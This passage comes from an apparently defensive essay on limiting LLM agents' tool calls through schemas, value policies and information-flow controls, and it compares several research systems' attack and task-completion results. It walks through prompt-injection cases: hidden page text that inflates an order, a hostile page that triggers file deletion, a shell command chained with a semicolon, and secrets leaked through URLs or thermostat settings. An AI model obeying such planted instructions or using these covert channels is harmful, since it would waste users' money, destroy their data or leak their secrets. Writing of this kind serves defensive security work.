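Using both methods makes sense. The decoder prevents most malformed calls and saves retries, while the owner's validator provides grounds for trust that an examiner can check. If the decoder works, the validator should rarely refuse a call, so each refusal is worth investigating.

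### A valid order for the wrong thing

Even with both in place, the guarantee covers only the call's shape and whether each closed field holds a permitted value. Google tells developers to validate values in their own application and to prepare for output that fits the schema but is wrong in meaning.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy one black cartridge. The product page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants that office customers must order 11 and choose express delivery. The model believes it and writes this call:

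```json
{"express": true, "quantity": 11}
```

The decoder permits every token, the validator returns the call unchanged, and the shop ships 11 cartridges by express. An office manager who really needed 11 cartridges by tomorrow would send the same call.

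## Deciding which valid tool calls to allow

Both fields of the cartridge order are closed, but many agents also have tools with open fields, where a schema rules out much less. A developer can sort an agent's tools by asking of each argument whether a reviewer could approve every permitted value in advance:

| Tool | Argument | Permitted values | The tool is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the thermostat | Temperature | Whole degrees from 16 to 24 | Closed |
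| Unlock a door | Door | FRONT or GARAGE | Closed |
| Pay a supplier | Payee | 40 listed suppliers | Partly closed |
| | Amount | $0.01 to $5,000 | |
| | Reference | Up to 20 letters, digits and spaces | |
| Send an email | Recipient, subject, body | Any address and any text | Open |
| Fetch a web page | Address | Any address | Open |
| Run a shell command | Command | Any text | Open |

An agent can still leak a password through the payment tool because the payment reference is long enough to hold one, and the payee would see it on a bank statement. Fetching a web page sends data as well as reading it, because the agent has to send the address to the site, whose owner can log it. If the agent adds a password to the end of the address, the owner can see it even if the page doesn't exist.

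Sorting tools by openness shows how much of the decision a reviewer can make in advance, but not how bad a mistake would be. The door tool, for example, has only two permitted values, yet one wrong call can let in a burglar.

A shell runs typed commands on a computer, and a tool that gives an agent access to one might have this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
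  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema rejects unlisted fields and wrong types, so an auditor who asks whether every tool has a strict schema will be told yes. But the tool's one argument is free text, so the schema accepts both `ls reports`, which lists the files in a folder, and `rm -r reports`, which deletes them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks for a summary of the news and a hostile page gets the agent to delete all the user's files with a valid call to such a tool.

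Checking the command string against a pattern doesn't help much. If the developer permits only commands that start with `ls`, the tool still accepts `ls reports; rm -r reports`, because a semicolon separates two commands. The developer could ban semicolons, but shells have several other ways to join commands, so the developer would again be keeping a list of bad content. It is safer to replace the shell with a tool that lists the files in one of five named folders.

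### One invoice, two checks

For the other tools, the developer can add a value policy, a rule enforced outside the model that limits which argument values a valid tool call may have in a given context. It checks a finished tool call the way Radiant Mercury's release rules check a finished message.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay the invoice that Harbor Supplies emailed this morning. The company has one open order with Harbor, number 2207, for $420 worth of paper. The agent reads the email and writes this call, with the amount in cents:

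```json
{"payee": "HARBOR SUPPLIES", "amount": 42000, "reference": "ORDER 2207"}
```

The schema is the one in the table above. The developer adds three rules:

1. The payee is the supplier that the user named.
2. The amount equals the unpaid balance of an order with that supplier.
3. The reference is the number of that order.

The two checks stop different mistakes:

| What is wrong with the call | Schema | Value policy |
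|---|---|---|
| The amount is "four hundred and twenty" | Stops it | |
| The payee is not on the list | Stops it | |
| The $420 goes to another listed supplier | Passes it | Stops it under rule 1 |
| Harbor gets $4,200 | Passes it | Stops it under rule 2 |
| Harbor gets $420 a second time | Passes it | Stops it under rule 2, since the balance is now zero |
| The reference is a password | Passes it | Stops it under rule 3 |
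| The paper never arrived | Passes it | Passes it, so a person has to check the delivery |
| A fraudster has had his own account number listed under Harbor's name | Passes it | Passes it, so a person has to phone Harbor |

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that the same rules would stop. A compromised flight-search tool returns a result with an extra note field, which tells the agent to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. The paper recommends checking every message in both directions against a schema and a policy. A strict schema for search results would reject the note, and the payment rules would block the payment if the note got through.

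The three rules permit exactly one payment to Harbor, because every value in it comes from the user's request or the order record. The text of the email can't change those values. This works only because somebody recorded the order. If a plumber sends a bill for an emergency repair, the amount has to come from the bill. The policy can do little more than cap that amount, so a person has to compare the bill with the work.

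### Rules about where a value came from

A developer could write the payment rules because the task was known in advance. A general assistant gets requests that nobody foresaw, so several research groups have instead based their policies on where data came from.

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, fixes its sequence of tool calls using only the user's request. It also records where each value came from and who may receive it, so that a policy can check both before a call runs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smart home to show that fixing the sequence does not protect the arguments. The owner asked the agent to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL read the message and granted access, as planned, but it granted access to the attacker.

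A rule against taking IDs from messages would have stopped this attack but also kept out the daughter. The owner's request required the agent to use an ID from a message, so the policy would have needed another source, such as a list of family members, to tell the two IDs apart.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES, a Microsoft system, because both use the dual-model split. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. The labels spread as the agent works:

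- If a model reads any untrusted text, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too.
- If a model combines a document for Ana, Ben and Carla with one for Ben, Carla and Dev, only Ben and Carla may read the result.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy allows a call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows data to go only to people on that data's list of readers. FIDES stores untrusted text in opaque variables to keep the planning model's own label trusted. A quarantined model can also answer a question about the text, with the answer limited to a certain type, much as in type-directed privilege separation. The label records the type, so a policy can let a yes or no from a stranger's email influence an action without allowing a sentence from the same email to do so.

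In the invoice task, FIDES would label the amount in the email as untrusted and refuse the payment under the first policy. Prompt Flow Integrity, built by Kim and colleagues, also uses opaque variables, but it would ask the user. It raises an alert when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer, showing the value, its source and the tool it is going to. The office manager could look at the $420, recognize the order and approve the payment. The system also raises an alert when the agent is about to follow instructions it found in untrusted data, such as an installation guide from the web.

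### Rules written for each request

Labels show where an amount came from, but not whether the user wanted to pay it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that starts from the user's request instead. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model reads the request and writes a policy for that task. The policy is a set of JSON Schema rules for each tool's arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows.

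Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
3. The agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name.
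4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The model that updates the policy reads untrusted text at steps 2 to 4, so an attacker could try to get it to add a harmful rule. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove statements in logic, to check whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, 6 percent of updates needed approval.

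The solver can't determine whether a narrower rule is the right one. If an attacker had tampered with the lookup at step 3 so that it returned "eve", the model might have restricted messages to Eve, and the solver would have accepted that rule because it was narrower. The invoice task has the same weakness. The first policy could name Harbor as the payee, but the request doesn't include the amount. If the email asked for $4,200, the model could restrict the amount to exactly that.

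*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on a language model to filter out hostile instructions when it updates a policy. The solver addresses this problem only if someone refuses bad expansions of the policy. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user, and 1.0 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The rate was 2.5 percent with a policy fixed at the start, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

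### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

All of these rules can approve calls that do harm only in combination. If a policy caps each payment at $5,000 and sets no other limit, an agent can pay out $50,000 in ten valid calls. The thermostat tool can leak secrets the same way the contact report can. Each choice among its nine settings carries about 3.2 bits, so an agent could send a 256-bit key to anyone who can see the display by setting the temperature 81 times.

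A running total would stop the ten payments. For other sequences, the policy has to consider how information moves between calls. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent for this purpose. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules whatever the agent decides. SEAgent draws a graph of each round of work, with an arrow whenever data passes between the user, an agent, a tool or a database. Each tool has fixed labels, for instance on whether it returns personal data and how sensitive its action is. The rules then refuse certain paths through the graph, such as these:

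- An agent reads highly sensitive personal data, and information from that step reaches the email tool.
- A tool returns unfiltered data from outside, and information from that step reaches a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.
- An unverified agent asks a trusted agent to use a sensitive tool, such as a door lock.

SEAgent blocks the combination of reading a medical record and sending an email, even if each is permitted on its own. It would also block a patient from emailing test results to a doctor, unless the owner changes the rule to require confirmation first. The second rule would stop the agent from paying Harbor if the email tool is labeled "external" and "unfiltered".

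The designer also has to decide how many earlier calls to count as part of a sequence. If SEAgent kept its graph forever, a web search in the morning could make it refuse an unrelated request in the afternoon. If it cleared the graph but left the search results in the agent's memory, it would miss an instruction hidden in those results that was meant to take effect during the next request. SEAgent therefore clears both the graph and the agent's memory after each round. If a later request needs an earlier result, SEAgent restores that result together with its arrows in the graph.

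SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. Its rules are therefore a list of bad sequences, and a bad sequence missing from the list gets through. Progent blocks calls by default, but it examines them one at a time. A whitelist of whole sequences would be stricter than either, and it would be better suited to an agent that does the same job every day than to a general assistant.

### What these defenses cost

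The four groups with test results measured attacks on AgentDojo or a modified version of it:

| Design | Tested by | Attacks, without → with the defense | Tasks completed, without → with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 152 successful attacks → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Kim and colleagues | 81.4% of tasks attacked → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% of attacks worked → 1.0% | About the same |
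| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues | 39.1% of attacks worked → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3%, on a different benchmark |

The attack figures cannot be compared across rows. Kim and colleagues, for example, counted a task as attacked if any attack on it worked, and they added attacks that use false information instead of hidden instructions. The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

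FIDES reduces task completion most in banking, from 98.8 to 52.5 percent. In many of these tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes everything afterwards untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues regard most of the failures as intended. Others happened because the model, GPT-4o, mixed up the names of variables. A stronger model, o1, raised completion in the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Better models should continue to reduce such mistakes, but they can't complete payments that the policy blocks.

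Prompt Flow Integrity avoids some of these refusals by shifting the decision to the user. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the user got an alert, so the 0 percent attack success rate holds only if users refuse every harmful request. Users got about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if the agent had asked about every call. The paper reports no false alarms, but it counts an alert as false only if no untrusted data reached a sensitive operation. An alert about Harbor's honest invoice would therefore count as correct, and a user who sees many such alerts may stop reading them.

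The small loss for SEAgent is harder to interpret, because the team measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks without attacks. The strictest rules apply when the agent acts on a stranger's text, and few of those tasks may require that. When the team rewrote the tasks as single requests, the rules wrongly blocked only two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. The result also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected.

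Progent's results look best because it judges a payment by whether it fits the task, so an agent that has read a stranger's email is still allowed to pay the right supplier. But its rules are only as good as the model that writes them. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the legitimate ones. When the team wrote the rules by hand, none of the attacks succeeded.

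### Secrets in a permitted open field

Suppose the agent is allowed to email Harbor about the order. A value policy can fix the recipient and subject line, but the body is free text. The agent could include the company's bank balance, either by following a hidden instruction or in an attempt to be helpful. Progent's rules can match patterns in the body, but they have the same limits as a guard's word list. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent also doesn't check the agent's reply to the user. That reply can contain a false statement or a harmful link.

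FIDES can restrict an email's body without interpreting it. If the model has read a bank statement that only company staff may see, only they may see anything it writes afterwards, so the email can't go to Harbor. This also blocks the harmless answer "We will pay on Friday" if the model checked the balance before writing it. A person can approve that sentence for release, or the developer can give the agent a payment day field that accepts only a fixed set of values.

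The labels also don't track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file and then sends Harbor a standard reminder only if the file mentions a dispute. The reminder contains nothing secret, but Harbor can infer the dispute from its arrival. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing call once the agent has read anything confidential.

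In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks by planting fake passwords with unique markers in an agent's workspace. They tested OpenClaw and two variants. OpenClaw runs continuously on a user's computer with access to files and accounts. Their software searched for the markers in nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages and log files. Across 15 combinations of agent software and model, between 20 and 70 percent of 406 attacks succeeded, although some attacks had goals other than stealing passwords. A simple search for a marker would miss a password that the agent had spelled backwards.

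Harmful content has also come through permitted channels in real-world use. Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious add-ons in the official marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. They also count over 130 security flaws that researchers disclosed in OpenClaw in 2026 alone, and warn that these expose users to silent data theft. Checking the form of the add-ons would have done little to stop them, because malicious instructions can have the same form as useful ones.

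### Why tactical messages are easier to settle

A contact report has a few features that most tool calls lack. A course of 275 means the same thing in every report. The site has written guidance on what each ally may know, and a release rule based on that guidance applies to thousands of reports. The correct course depends on the ship's actual heading, not on what anybody wants.

The right argument for a tool call depends on the task. Shi and colleagues point out that sending an email is correct when the user asks the agent to update Alice, but may be an attack when the user has only asked for a summary of unread messages. The two calls can be identical. A reviewer can compare a release rule with the guidance before any message arrives, but to judge a value policy for a new request, the reviewer has to know what the user wants. In practice, another language model often makes that judgment.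 Software then enforces the policy consistently, though possibly nobody has examined it.

Progent also accepts fixed rules that an organization writes by hand and that apply to every task. These are closer to release rules, because a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model proposes. But they have to be loose enough to allow every legitimate request. A company can write a fixed rule that forbids all payments above $5,000, but not one that requires the payee to be Harbor.

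An agent with a single job doesn't need to be so flexible, and a developer can give it tools as settled as a contact report. The payment tool could have just one argument, chosen from the current list of unpaid orders:

```json
{"order": 2207}
```

The payment program looks up the payee and the amount itself. The list is short enough to review, there is no reference field, and the three payment rules are now part of the tool. If this is the agent's only way to act, a hostile email can make the company pay a recorded order too early or pay the wrong one first, but it can't send money to a stranger. The model is still useful because it matches emails of all kinds to the right order.

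Some evidence suggests that removing features helps. When Niu and colleagues replaced OpenClaw with SeClaw, a security-focused variant, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 fell from 70 to 22 percent. This was partly because SeClaw can't load plug-ins bundled with add-ons, although it also has active defenses. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 22 percent on all three versions, so the benefit also depends on the model.

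Narrow tools also leave some work undone. The one-argument payment tool can't pay the plumber, and people often want an assistant for tasks that no list covers. A customer who complains about a late delivery expects an answer to that complaint, so the body of the email has to be free text. The agent can write a draft, and an employee can read it before it goes out, as the Navy's reviewer does with messages that Radiant Mercury can't handle.
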